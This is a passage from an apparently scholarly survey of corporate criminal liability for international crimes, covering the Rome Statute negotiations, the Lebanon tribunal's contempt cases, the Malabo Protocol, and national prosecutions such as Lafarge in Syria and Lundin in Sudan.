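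McCloy also gave Krupp his property back. A British newsreel of the time, Learning on Screen's *Krupp's Millions*, reported that he did so because he thought it unfair for Krupp to be the only war criminal whose property was confiscated. Tablet's *American Clemency for Nazi War Criminals* recounts that McCloy's clemency board had recommended a shorter sentence on the ground that Krupp had not really been in charge of his company during the war. Critics accused McCloy of courting West Germany, whose rearmament Washington wanted after the Korean War began in 1950.

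The releases did not overturn the tribunals' rulings on the law, but they made the punishment much lighter. Farben's break-up lasted longer, although its business carried on in successor companies such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst.

### The French proposal at Rome

In June 1998 governments met in Rome to agree on the statute of a permanent International Criminal Court. France proposed that the court should be able to try companies, and a working group revised the proposal during the conference. The United Nations' *Working Paper on Article 23, Paragraphs 5 and 6* (1998) contains the version of 3 July.

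The proposal covered corporations whose real or dominant aim was private profit. It excluded states, public bodies exercising state authority, international organisations and non-profit organisations. The prosecutor could charge a company and a person together or separately, but the court could convict the company only if it had also convicted the person of the same crime. That person had to have been in a position of control under the law of the country where the company was registered. The person also had to have committed the crime on the company's behalf, in the course of its activities and with its explicit consent.

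If these rules had applied to Farben's use of slave labour, a prosecutor could have argued that Fritz ter Meer, a managing board member whom the Nuremberg tribunal convicted, controlled the company and was acting for it. Explicit consent would have been harder to prove. The tribunal complained of large gaps in the evidence about when and where Farben had set its policies. The company might have escaped liability if its board had left no record of its approval, or if the defendant had died before the verdict. The draft would have worked best against a small firm with a dominant owner, or a company like Krupp.

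The delegates did not reach agreement before the conference ended on 17 July. The usual explanation is that many countries, including Germany, did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law. The court was meant to step in only when national courts were unwilling or unable to act, so a country that could not prosecute companies might have lost every such case to the court. Delegates were also short of time, with much of the statute still to settle.

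Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the court "jurisdiction over natural persons", meaning human beings. The court can still try an executive for ordering a crime or helping someone else commit it, but it cannot try the company.

Article 25 limits what one court may hear, and states can reject a procedure without rejecting the duty behind it. Opponents of corporate liability therefore go too far when they treat the article as proof that international law does not recognise such liability. Still, the disagreement at Rome suggests that in 1998 criminal liability for companies was not yet part of customary international law.

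Article 25 also leaves countries free to go further in their own law. The University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons* presents it alongside a French provision that makes companies liable for crimes against humanity and allows a court to confiscate everything they own. In 2014 African states adopted a treaty, the Malabo Protocol, that would give a regional court the jurisdiction over companies that the Rome conference withheld from the International Criminal Court.

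## International and regional courts that can try companies

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a smaller court than the International Criminal Court, tried two Lebanese media companies for contempt (interfering with a court's work) in 2015 and 2016 and convicted one of them. The African states' Malabo Protocol would allow companies to be tried for much graver crimes, including genocide, but only one state has ratified it.

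### The Lebanese contempt cases

The UN Security Council set up the tribunal in 2007 to try those responsible for the attack that killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, in February 2005. It sat in the Netherlands and mainly applied Lebanese criminal law. In August 2012 the television station Al Jadeed, run by the company New TV, broadcast five programmes about people it presented as the tribunal's confidential witnesses. A tribunal judge ordered the station to remove the programmes, but they were still online in April 2013. In January 2013 the newspaper Al Akhbar, run by the company Akhbar Beirut, published two articles that purported to identify 32 witnesses. The articles included names, photographs and home addresses, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

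A year later the tribunal charged both companies, along with Karma al-Khayat, a senior news manager at Al Jadeed, and Ibrahim al-Amin, the editor of Al Akhbar. The charges rested on Rule 60 *bis* of the tribunal's rules of procedure, which covers "any person who" knowingly and wilfully interferes with the administration of justice. Judge Nicola Lettieri, who heard the contempt cases, decided in July 2014 that "person" meant a human being and dismissed the charges against New TV. In October an appeals panel reversed him by two votes to one.

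Another rule required the judges to interpret "person" in line with the spirit of the tribunal's Statute, using a ranked list of sources. Ventura (2016), in *The Prosecution of Corporations before a Hybrid International Criminal Tribunal*, describes how the majority applied that list. They began with ordinary meaning and observed that lawyers use "person" for companies as well as people. They gave no weight to the Statute's masculine pronouns, because only the English version had any. They then looked at human rights standards and the law of more than 44 countries, and found that most legal systems hold companies accountable in some form, though not always in a criminal court. They also found remarks in the post-war trials of German industrialists that companies could break international law. They read the Rome Statute's silence on companies as limiting only the International Criminal Court.

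The last source was Article 210 of the Lebanese Criminal Code, which makes companies criminally liable, so a Lebanese broadcaster could have foreseen a prosecution. The majority concluded that corporate criminal liability was "on the verge" of becoming a general principle of law, but conceded that international law did not yet oblige states to impose it.

Judge Walid Akoum dissented. He thought criminal law must be written down and read strictly, with any doubt resolved in favour of the accused. In most of the majority's examples, a legislature or a treaty had expressly made companies liable, which Rule 60 *bis* did not do.

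Lettieri refused to follow the panel when the same question arose in the Akhbar Beirut case. He held in the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on Motion Challenging Jurisdiction* (2014) that trying a company under Rule 60 *bis* would break the principle that nobody may be punished without a clear law in force at the time. He also wrote that the majority seemed to apply a doctrine of "substantive justice", which he associated with Soviet and Nazi criminal law. A second appeals panel, which included two of the first panel's three judges, unanimously overruled him in January 2015. It said the earlier decision had created no new offence and had settled only who could stand trial.

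Ventura points out that if the principle applies only to the definition of offences, it is hard to see why the judges took such trouble to show that a Lebanese company could have foreseen its prosecution. Their argument is much weaker without Lebanese law, so a German company, whose country does not hold companies criminally liable, would have had a better defence. The decisions are therefore fairly weak evidence that international law in general makes companies criminally liable. They also concerned an offence against the tribunal's own proceedings, and Ventura infers that the tribunal could not have tried a company for the terrorist attacks it was set up to judge.

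### One acquittal and one unpaid fine

Lettieri used Lebanese law to decide when an employee's crime counts as the company's, because the appeals judges had not said and he found no treaty, custom or general principle that answered the question. The prosecutor had to prove that a specific director, manager, representative or authorised employee had committed the offence, and had done so on the company's behalf or with its means.

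Lettieri acquitted New TV and al-Khayat over the broadcasts. He convicted al-Khayat of leaving the programmes online and fined her €10,000, but acquitted New TV of that charge because she had lacked the authority to act for it. The prosecutor had also pointed to another news manager, Mariam al-Bassam, but Lettieri could not be sure she had been able to take the programmes down.

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Public Redacted Version of Judgment on Appeal* (2016) left New TV's acquittal in place and cleared al-Khayat as well. A tribunal official had emailed her the removal order, but nobody had proved that the email reached her inbox, and it might have gone to her junk folder. The judges held that a court may convict on circumstantial evidence only if guilt is the one reasonable conclusion.

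The prosecutor, Kenneth Scott, objected to the requirement that a single person be guilty. He argued that it would allow small companies to be convicted but leave large, complex ones generally immune, and he cited the Malabo Protocol as a model without this requirement. The judges did not decide the issue of principle, because Scott had not named the people who had together committed the offence, so a different rule would not have changed the result.

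They did agree with Lettieri that international law offered no clear rule for attributing a person's crime to a company. Only 17 months earlier, two of the three had described corporate criminal liability as nearly a general principle of law. The two positions are compatible, since countries can agree that companies should answer for crimes and still disagree about when a company has committed one. But a court has to settle when a company has committed a crime before it can convict one.

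The Special Tribunal for Lebanon (STL) convicted Akhbar Beirut of contempt in July 2016. Hakimi (2017), in *In re Akhbar Beirut & Al Amin*, calls this the first international judicial decision to hold a corporate entity criminally responsible. Judge Lettieri fined the company €6,000 and al-Amin €20,000, and neither appealed. Al-Amin faced up to seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine, according to International Justice Monitor's *STL Appeals Chamber Decides It Can Prosecute Legal Persons for Contempt*, while a company could only be fined.

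The tribunal had difficulty collecting the fines. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Order on Payment of Fine Pursuant to Rule 135* (2016) records that the company's representatives refused by telephone to accept the sentencing papers, so Lebanese officials posted them on the glass of an information desk in the company's building. Both defendants missed the payment deadline. Al-Amin's fine was paid in August 2018, but the company's was still outstanding that October, as Naharnet's *STL* reported from a tribunal statement. The judge could convert an unpaid fine into up to a year in prison, but a company can't be imprisoned, so the tribunal depended on the Lebanese authorities to collect the company's fine.

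The tribunal closed at the end of 2023. Its decisions had some influence on the drafting of other statutes. In July 2015 the Security Council considered creating a tribunal for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine, and the draft statute expressly covered contempt by legal persons. Russia vetoed the proposal, but Ventura notes that no Council member objected to the contempt clause.

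### How Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol would work

The African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol on 27 June 2014. It would add a criminal section to the planned African Court of Justice and Human Rights, and Article 46C would give that section jurisdiction over companies. Jessie Chella explains in the *ILA Reporter* (2021) that she and Eric Colvin had drafted the article's provisions as an academic proposal for the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, and presented them at a conference in Johannesburg in 2010. The head of the Pan African Lawyers Union, which was drafting the Protocol for the African Union, was in the audience, and the Lawyers Union used their text.

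A hypothetical example shows how the article's six clauses work together. A gold-mining company pays a militia every month to keep the road to its mine open. The militia spends the money on weapons and kills villagers as part of a systematic attack on civilians, which is a crime against humanity.

The first clause gives the court jurisdiction over legal persons "with the exception of States". This plainly covers the mining company, probably even if a government owned it, since a state-owned company is usually a separate legal person. The heading of Article 46C, "Corporate Criminal Liability", leaves some doubt about whether the African court could try other bodies, such as political parties or charities. There is also no rule on when a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's acts, so if a subsidiary made the payments, prosecutors would have to prove the parent's own part in them.

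Under the second clause, prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that it was the company's policy "to do the act which constituted the offence". Companies rarely write such a policy down, so the third clause lets the court attribute one to the company where it is "the most reasonable explanation" of what the company did. Suppose the mine's board never voted on paying the militia, but the payments appeared in two annual budgets and continued under a new manager. A policy of paying would explain this better than a series of individual lapses.

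That standard looks lower than the one applied to al-Khayat, who was cleared because guilt was not the only reasonable conclusion. Chella compares it to how judges infer what a legislature intended by an unclear statute, and she warns that proving criminal intent is very different. A careful court would probably still require proof beyond reasonable doubt and use the third clause only to decide what counts as a policy.

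In this example, a policy of paying wouldn't prove that the company intended to kill, unless it had wanted the villagers gone, say to enlarge the mine. The likelier charge is complicity. Article 28N of the Protocol covers anyone who "aids or abets" a listed crime. The Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, but Article 28N does not. The international tribunals for Rwanda and Sierra Leone asked only whether the accomplice knew the help would assist the crime. If the African judges applied the same test, the mining company could be guilty even though it cared only about the road.

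Knowledge would then be the main issue at trial. Suppose the finance officer knows the company is paying the militia but thinks the militia is a guard service, while the security chief knows the militia is killing villagers but thinks the payments stopped last year. Neither knows that the company is funding the killers. The fourth clause attributes to the company any relevant information that someone within it possessed, and the fifth applies even where the information is "divided between corporate personnel". The court could therefore combine what the two employees knew and find that the company knew it was funding the killers. Under the Lebanese test, which requires one guilty person, the company would probably be acquitted.

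The objection is that a company could be convicted based on knowledge that no human being had. Chella notes that this theory of collective knowledge developed largely in the United States and has met with caution in other legal systems. The fourth clause goes further by including "constructive" knowledge, which usually means what the company should have known. Together, the two clauses could come close to allowing a company to be convicted of a crime against humanity for carelessness. But a large company decides how its information flows, and under the Lebanese test it could protect itself by not letting its departments share information. Adding the employees' knowledge together seems fairer in a case like this one, because any company paying an armed group has an obvious reason to ask what the group is doing.

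The sixth clause keeps individuals liable for the same crimes. The finance officer and the security chief might both have a defence, but a regional director who had seen both sets of facts and approved the next payment could stand trial as an accomplice. The company could be tried without the director's conviction, which the French proposal of 1998 would have required.

Chella herself lists several gaps in the Protocol. It does not say when a company and its managers should be tried together. Its penalties include fines and forfeiture, which would work against a company, but none designed for companies, such as dissolution or an order to replace the directors. She would also have the court consider whether a company's culture encouraged the crime. She took that idea from Australia's criminal code, though she reports that nobody had successfully prosecuted a company under the code's provisions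 on corporate liability.

### The crimes it covers

Article 28A lists fourteen crimes. Genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression also fall within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. The other ten are unconstitutional change of government, piracy, terrorism, mercenarism, corruption, money laundering, trafficking in persons, trafficking in drugs, trafficking in hazardous wastes and the illicit exploitation of natural resources.

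Companies are more likely to be involved in several of these crimes than in genocide. The natural resources offence includes mining without an agreement with the state, or under an agreement obtained by corruption, if the conduct is serious enough to affect the stability of a state or region. The gold-mining company might therefore face charges over its licence as well as its payments. It could be charged even if it were based outside Africa, because the court could hear cases about crimes committed on the territory of a state that had joined.

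The study *Article 46C of the Malabo Protocol* describes the provision as the first to give an international or regional criminal court jurisdiction over corporations. The Lebanon tribunal's judges found jurisdiction over companies only by interpreting a rule on contempt, whereas African governments wrote it into a treaty, which would answer Judge Akoum's objection.

### Why the African court does not exist

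The Protocol needs fifteen ratifications to take effect. Angola deposited the first on 31 May 2024 (Schettini 2026, *Is It Time to Reconsider the Creation of an African Criminal Court?*), and it was still the only one in June 2026 (Ayuko, *The “Impunity Clause” by Another Name*). Nine other states had signed by early 2019 without ratifying. The court that the Protocol would enlarge does not exist. The 2008 treaty that would create it also needs fifteen ratifications, and *Civil Society Perspectives on the Criminal Chamber of the African Court* (Olugbuo 2018) counted seven.

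Most of the public argument has been about presidents rather than companies. Article 46A *bis*, which critics call the impunity clause, bars the court from charging serving heads of state or government, and "other senior state officials based on their functions", while they hold office. The leaders adopted the clause after the International Criminal Court charged President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan and Kenya's president and deputy president. Ayuko describes it as a bargain meant to persuade sitting leaders to join.

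The Rome Statute allows no such immunity. In 2019 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges went further and held that customary international law had never recognised a head of state's immunity before an international court. Some scholars think the judges relied on too little state practice. Even if those scholars are right, the immunity clause protects people when they have the most power to commit the listed crimes.

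It would also produce odd results in corporate cases. If a serving defence minister had arranged the mining company's payments to the militia, the court could try the company and its directors but could not try the minister until he or she left office.

The Protocol's defenders reply that the immunity is temporary and that the court would still be useful. Hajer Gueldich, the African Union's Legal Counsel, acknowledged the criticism in the Union's *The African Court of Justice and Human Rights* (2024) but called the Protocol an important initiative for regional accountability. Donald Deya, one of the drafters, answered the charge that leaders wanted a shield from the International Criminal Court by saying that the new court was a long-term project, unlikely to help anyone already under investigation. Olugbuo adds that the International Criminal Court can charge only a few people even at full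 capacity. This argument is stronger for companies, because that court can't try them at all.

Cost is a further obstacle. The African Union asked the Pan African Lawyers Union to study how much a criminal chamber would add to the court's costs. The enlarged court would need a prosecutor's office and a defence office as well as judges and a registry. Corporate cases could be especially expensive, since investigators would have to trace payments across borders and establish who knew what inside an uncooperative company.

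Ayuko suspects that the delay is more than administrative, and that no immunity clause would be generous enough to make political elites comfortable with a standing criminal court. That is plausible, but few states have ratified the 2008 treaty either, and it has no criminal jurisdiction, which suggests that governments are also reluctant to join any new court. The corporate provisions could further discourage ratification because, as Chella observes, states that depend on foreign investment have reasons not to prosecute the investors.

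### The proposed convention on crimes against humanity

Governments at the UN are negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity that takes a much more cautious approach to companies. Unlike genocide and war crimes, these crimes have no treaty of their own. In 2019 the International Law Commission adopted draft articles for one. The draft would require states to make crimes against humanity punishable under their own law and to prosecute or extradite suspects, but it would not create a court.

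Draft Article 6(8) would require each state to take measures to establish the criminal, civil or administrative liability of legal persons, but only "where appropriate" and subject to "the provisions of its national law". This would bind companies only indirectly, and more weakly than the OECD's bribery convention does, because the draft clause does not require effective penalties. A state whose law did not make companies liable for crimes against humanity could argue that, under that law, no such liability was appropriate.

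The clause is flexible because one that accommodates every legal system is less likely to endanger the rest of the treaty than one like the French proposal. Campaigners want the treaty to go further, and TRIAL International's *The Liability of Legal Persons in the Future Convention* (2026) proposes amendments that would replace the clause with a comprehensive provision.

The negotiations are at an early stage. A preparatory committee held its first session in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026, and governments had until 30 April to propose amendments to the draft. According to the United Nations, the committee will receive a compiled text at its second session, from 12 to 15 April 2027. The conference to conclude the treaty will meet for three weeks in 2028 and three in 2029.

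If the conference adopts Article 6(8) unchanged, the consequences for the mining company will depend on where it is based and where prosecutors or victims can bring a case. One country might prosecute it as an accomplice to crimes against humanity, another might let the villagers sue for compensation, and a third might do nothing and still claim to have complied with the treaty.

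## National prosecutions of companies and executives for complicity in international crimes

Many countries let their courts try people for helping others commit international crimes, and some let them try companies too. The usual charge is complicity, also called aiding and abetting. It suits business cases because companies seldom commit atrocities themselves, but some pay or sell goods to the people who do.

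### What a prosecutor must prove

Between 1985 and 1988 the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing. Iraq made mustard gas from it and used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. After two appeals, his final sentence in 2009 was 16.5 years.

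To convict van Anraat as an accomplice, the Dutch judges had to find that Iraqi forces had carried out unlawful gas attacks, but no court needed to convict the Iraqi officers first. The prosecutors also had to show that van Anraat's deliveries had substantially helped the attacks. An accomplice's help need not be indispensable, so he could not have defended himself by showing that Iraq could have found another seller.

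The mental element was harder to prove. The judges did not believe Van Anraat's claim that he thought the chemical was for Iraq's textile industry. But they acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show he knew that Iraq's leaders intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. An accomplice's state of mind has to match the particular crime, so knowing generally that a customer is brutal is not enough.

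### Knowledge or purpose

Lawyers disagree about whether an accomplice must have meant to make the crime easier (a purpose test) or need only have known that their help would do so (a knowledge test). Van Anraat wanted money and may not have cared what Iraq did with the gas, so a court applying a strict purpose test might have acquitted him.

Supporters of the purpose test rely on the Rome Statute, which uses it. In 1998, 120 states voted for the statute, so it is good evidence of what governments would accept. The test also protects ordinary trade. A company that sells fuel to a government may know that the army commits some crimes, but few people would call every such supplier a war criminal.

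Supporters of a knowledge test answer that the Rome Statute governs only the International Criminal Court, and that the British judges in the Zyklon B case and the later UN tribunals asked what the accomplice knew. A purpose test would also excuse nearly every company, since companies usually act for profit. The Statute itself does not require purpose in every case, because another clause covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it. Knowledge seems to be the better-supported test in customary international law, and most ordinary suppliers would not be liable under it because an accomplice must also have given substantial help.

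Help given to an organisation that also does lawful work is harder to judge. In 2013 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief, because he had not "specifically directed" his aid to the Bosnian Serb army towards its crimes. The Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected that requirement later the same year, and other judges of the Yugoslav tribunal abandoned it in 2014. The concern behind the requirement remains, and it matters for any company that deals with a state's armed forces.

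National courts mostly apply their own law on complicity, which can require less than knowledge. Dutch law accepts conditional intent, meaning that the accused knowingly took a considerable chance that the crime would happen. The Dutch timber trader Guus Kouwenhoven ran a large logging company in Liberia under President Charles Taylor. In 2017 a Dutch appeal court found that he had supplied Taylor's government with weapons despite a UN embargo, and had let its forces use his company's staff and vehicles. The judges held that he had accepted a considerable chance that those forces would commit war crimes, and sentenced him to 19 years in prison.

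### When a crime counts as the company's

Van Anraat and Kouwenhoven stood trial as individuals. To convict a company, a court must also decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's, and the rules for this differ between countries.

Suppose a regional sales manager sells trucks to a militia, knows that it uses them to massacre villagers, and hides the deal from head office. An American federal court could convict the company, because an employee's crime counts as the employer's if it was committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. An English court applying the traditional rule would probably acquit the company, because only crimes by its "directing mind and will", usually its directors, count as its own. Parliament extended the rule to senior managers in 2023, but only for economic crimes.

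Under French law, a company is liable if one of its organs or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. A director qualifies, and so does someone to whom the directors have delegated real authority, so the result would depend on the sales manager's powers. Dutch courts apply a looser test, attributing conduct to the company when that is reasonable, for instance because the conduct was part of its normal business. Swedish law does not treat a company as an offender, but a court can fine it and confiscate its gains when someone commits a crime in the course of its business.

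Legal systems generally attribute knowledge to a company in the same way they attribute conduct. If a sales manager's acts count as the company's, so does the manager's knowledge. Few systems go as far as the Malabo Protocol, which would let a court combine what different employees knew.

### Lafarge in Syria

Lafarge, a French cement maker, opened a $680 million plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria in 2010. The plant belonged to Lafarge Cement Syria, a local company in which Lafarge indirectly held more than 98 per cent. Civil war broke out the next year. According to the *Decision* (2021) of the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, the foreign managers moved to Egypt in 2012 and ran the plant from there, while the Syrian employees kept working at risk of extortion and kidnapping. As armed groups took control of the area one after another, the subsidiary paid them through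 intermediaries.

The money bought safe passage through checkpoints, and raw materials from suppliers that the groups controlled. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York reports in *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support* that the managers also negotiated to pay Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that later seized the plant, 750 Syrian pounds for each ton of cement sold. In return, they expected IS to block or tax cheaper Turkish cement. In July 2014 a senior Lafarge executive wrote that the company was ready to share the "cake", meaning profit. Managers hid the arrangements with false invoices, personal email accounts and a backdated contract.

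In November 2016 eleven employees and two campaign groups, Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), filed a criminal complaint against Lafarge in Paris. In June 2018 investigating judges charged the company itself with financing terrorism, endangering its employees' lives, breaking an embargo and complicity in crimes against humanity. They also ordered it to deposit €30 million ahead of a possible trial, according to TRIAL International's *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others*. A charge at this stage requires only evidence making it likely that the accused took part.

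In 2019 the Paris appeal court struck out the complicity charge. It accepted that there was evidence of IS's crimes near the plant and of Lafarge's regular payments. But it applied something close to a purpose test, and found that paying to keep the plant running did not show that Lafarge intended to be associated with the crimes.

The Court of Cassation reversed them in September 2021. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic victory before French Supreme Court on the indictment of multinational Lafarge* summarises the ruling as holding that knowingly transferring millions of dollars to an organisation whose sole purpose is criminal is enough for complicity. Lafarge's commercial motive made no difference. The court clearly chose the knowledge test, but the words "sole purpose" limit the ruling's reach. A company that pays a government whose army commits war crimes could still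 argue that the government's purpose is not solely criminal, because it also runs schools and hospitals.

The appeal court restored the charge in May 2022, and Lafarge appealed again. In January 2024 the Court of Cassation (Cour de cassation, 2024) refused to let the company argue that French courts had no jurisdiction, because Lafarge had not raised the point in its earlier appeal. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2024) reports that the decision confirmed the complicity charge. The decision did not establish that Lafarge was guilty. The judges also struck out the charge of endangering the employees' lives, because that offence requires the breach of a safety duty in French law.

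### The Paris conviction

The investigating judges sent the terrorist financing case to trial separately. On 13 April 2026 the Paris criminal court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals. The court's summary puts the payments to IS, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham, mainly in 2013 and 2014, at €5,593,897 (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026). An internal investigation had found about $15.6 million, but that total included payments to other groups, such as the Free Syrian Army.

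Financing terrorism is easier to prove than complicity in a crime against humanity because the prosecutor need not connect a payment to any particular atrocity. The Court of Cassation ruled in 2021 that it was enough for the payer to know the recipient would use the money for terrorist acts, even if no such act followed and the payer did not want one. The minutes of a September 2013 security meeting were good evidence of this knowledge. They recorded that it was becoming hard to operate without negotiating, directly or indirectly, with networks classed as terrorist.

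Lafarge's lawyers argued that the groups had extorted the money, but the judges said the emails did not show extortion. According to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), they found that the company could have closed the plant and that it had sought benefits from IS, including help against Turkish competitors. The Krupp tribunal had rejected the defence of necessity for much the same reason. The Paris judges also found that French intelligence had not asked Lafarge to stay in Syria, and said that such a request would not have been a defence.

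The parent company's liability depended on what its executives knew and did. The court found that Christian Herrault, a deputy managing director, had guided and approved the payments, and that Bruno Lafont, the chairman and chief executive, had let the plant keep operating while knowing precisely whom it was financing. Lafarge was guilty "through the action of its organs or representatives", meaning it was liable for what its own leaders did, not simply for owning a subsidiary. If Lafont and Herrault had known nothing, prosecutors would have had much more trouble convicting the parent.

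Gide's *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), an analysis by a French business law firm, objects that the judges reduced the mental element to nothing and took too broad a view of a parent company's liability. The first criticism has some force. Knowing that a group is terrorist is different from knowing that it will spend a given payment on terrorism, and the judges moved quickly from one to the other. The difference matters little for IS, because any money it received freed other money for attacks. It would matter more for a group that also governed territory peacefully.

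Lafont received six years in prison and Herrault five, and each was fined €225,000. Bruno Pescheux, who had run the Syrian subsidiary, also received five years, and his successor, Frédéric Jolibois, received three, with two years suspended. The intermediaries and security managers received between 18 months and seven years. The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the maximum for a company under French law, which is five times the maximum for an individual. It also fined Lafarge and the four executives a joint €4.57 million for breaching sanctions.

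These convictions are not final. Arab News' *Cement maker Lafarge appeals terrorism funding condemnation* (2026) reported on 28 April that Lafarge and its eight co-defendants had all appealed. Lafont and Herrault had gone to prison straight from the courtroom, but the appeal court ordered their release on bail on 26 May. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026) explains that supervision was enough to ensure they returned for the new hearing.

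More than 190 employees had joined the case, according to ECCHR's *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026), but the employees received nothing because the judges applied a rule that terrorist financing harms only the public interest and has no individual victims. The investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity therefore has practical as well as symbolic importance for them. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *The Lafarge case* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

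### The American guilty plea

Lafarge had already admitted much of this in the United States. In October 2022 the company and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in Brooklyn to conspiring to provide material support to IS and the al-Nusra Front. A judge sentenced them the same day to probation and $777.78 million in penalties ($90.78 million in fines and $687 million in forfeiture). The case was the US Justice Department's first prosecution of a company for material support of terrorism.

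The American penalties were about eleven times the subsidiary's $70.3 million in sales during the conspiracy. Even if Lafarge pays the joint fine alone, its French fines come to roughly a tenth of those sales and barely exceed the money that went to the armed groups. A French fine of that size would not deter a large company by itself, though the prospect of prison might deter its managers. Nobody went to prison in the American case, because the only defendants were companies.

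Much of the American penalty fell on people who had no part in the payments, because the Swiss company Holcim took over Lafarge in 2015. American prosecutors say that Lafarge's executives did not disclose the payments, but also that Holcim did not check the Syrian business before or after the deal. The penalty gives future buyers a reason to check the companies they acquire more carefully.

### Lundin in Sudan

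The Swedish case concerns the dealings of Lundin Oil, now called Orrön Energy, with the government of Sudan. The company found oil in 1999 in Block 5A, a concession in what is now South Sudan, while Sudan was fighting a civil war. Prosecutors charged Ian Lundin, the chief executive from 1998 to 2002, and Alex Schneiter, a vice president, with complicity in war crimes.

PAX's *Final hearing in the Lundin case* (2026) sets out the allegation that between 1999 and 2003 the two men repeatedly asked the government for military protection, although they knew that its army and allied militias were systematically committing war crimes. PAX is the Dutch peace organisation that took the matter to prosecutors in 2010. Justice Info's *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* reports the prosecutors' claim that aircraft then bombed the area, helicopter gunships fired on civilians, and soldiers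 plundered villages and burned crops to clear the way for exploration.

The prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. They also want the court to confiscate about €230 million from the company. The 2021 indictment based the forfeiture on the company's profit from the 2003 sale of its stake in the block, rather than on its ability to pay.

Both men deny the charges and say the company never had the relationship with Sudan's government that the prosecution describes. The defence can also point out that asking a state for security is normal and that the army had its own reasons to fight for the area. Swedish law makes the prosecutors' task somewhat easier, because an accomplice need only have furthered the crime "by advice or deed", and it can be enough that he saw the risk and was indifferent to whether it came about. But the judges must still connect the requests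 to the attacks. That connection is harder to prove than in a case about payments to IS, because protecting an oil field is lawful in itself and the army did not need Lundin's money or encouragement to wage war.

The trial ended on 28 May 2026, but the court has not yet ruled. It had planned to do so on 3 December but postponed the judgment to 17 February 2027 because the judges needed more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Per E. Samuelson, one of the defence lawyers, told Johansson (*Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026) that he expected a full acquittal and found any other outcome unthinkable.

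### Delay and evidence

If the Stockholm court rules on time, its judgment will come more than 23 years after the last of the alleged requests. The investigation took over a decade and produced an 80,000-page report, and the trial ran for 243 days, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner*. Disputes over jurisdiction caused part of the delay. Schneiter is Swiss and did not live in Sweden, and the Swedish Supreme Court ruled only in 2022 that Sweden could try him. Lafarge was convicted sooner, about twelve years after the payments, but the appeal will prolong the case.

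Documents seem to make the biggest difference in these prosecutions. Lafarge's managers left emails, minutes and accounts, and testimony from Syrian employees undermined the claim that the plant had stayed open for their benefit. In the Lundin case, the court heard 92 witnesses, including 34 South Sudanese victims, testify about events two decades earlier. PAX says some of those witnesses have faced threats and attacks, and Swedish police are investigating whether the two defendants had a role in them.

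Kouwenhoven's case shows how fragile testimony can be. A Dutch appeal court acquitted him of all charges in 2008 because it found the witnesses unreliable. The Supreme Court ordered a new hearing, which led to the conviction in 2017, some fifteen years after the crimes. By then he was living in South Africa, and the Netherlands had to seek his extradition.

Such cases are becoming more common, at least in France. The think tank Le Club des juristes (2025) counted 13 criminal proceedings there in the first half of 2024 against companies over complicity in international crimes and similar offences. All were still at the investigation stage.

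### International crimes and national offences

The Dutch courts convicted van Anraat and Kouwenhoven under a statute that punished violations of "the laws and customs of war", so the judges had to work out what international law prohibited. The Lundin charge, *grovt folkrättsbrott* (gross crime against international law), is similar, because the statute in force at the time referred to treaties and recognised principles of humanitarian law. International law therefore defines the crime, while national law determines who is an accomplice and what the penalty is. But the accused are individuals, and Orrön Energy faces only financial consequences.

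Lafarge's conviction for financing terrorism has a weaker connection to international law. The French Criminal Code defines the offence, but a 1999 UN convention requires states to criminalise terrorist financing and make companies liable for it, so Lafarge broke an indirect corporate duty. The sanctions charge comes closer to a direct duty, because EU regulations themselves forbid companies to make funds available to listed groups. Whether those regulations count as international law depends on what kind of legal system the EU is, which has long been disputed.

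Before the verdict, Professor Sharon Weill argued in Justice Info's *Lafarge trial* (2026) that the case could mark a step beyond Nuremberg. It does in that the defendant is a company, but less so in the charge, because the Nuremberg tribunals convicted businessmen of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the Paris court has so far convicted Lafarge of neither. *The Lafarge Judgement's Influence on International Criminal Law* (2026), from the Bochum research institute IFHV, argues that the judgment is more than a domestic decision. The judgment may well influence other courts, but it does not hold that international law binds companies.

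If the open investigation leads to a conviction, a French court will have found a company guilty of taking part in a crime against humanity, apparently the first such verdict anywhere. But the court would be applying French rules on corporate liability, so a prosecutor in a country without such rules could not bring the same case.

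## Civil suits against companies for violations of international law

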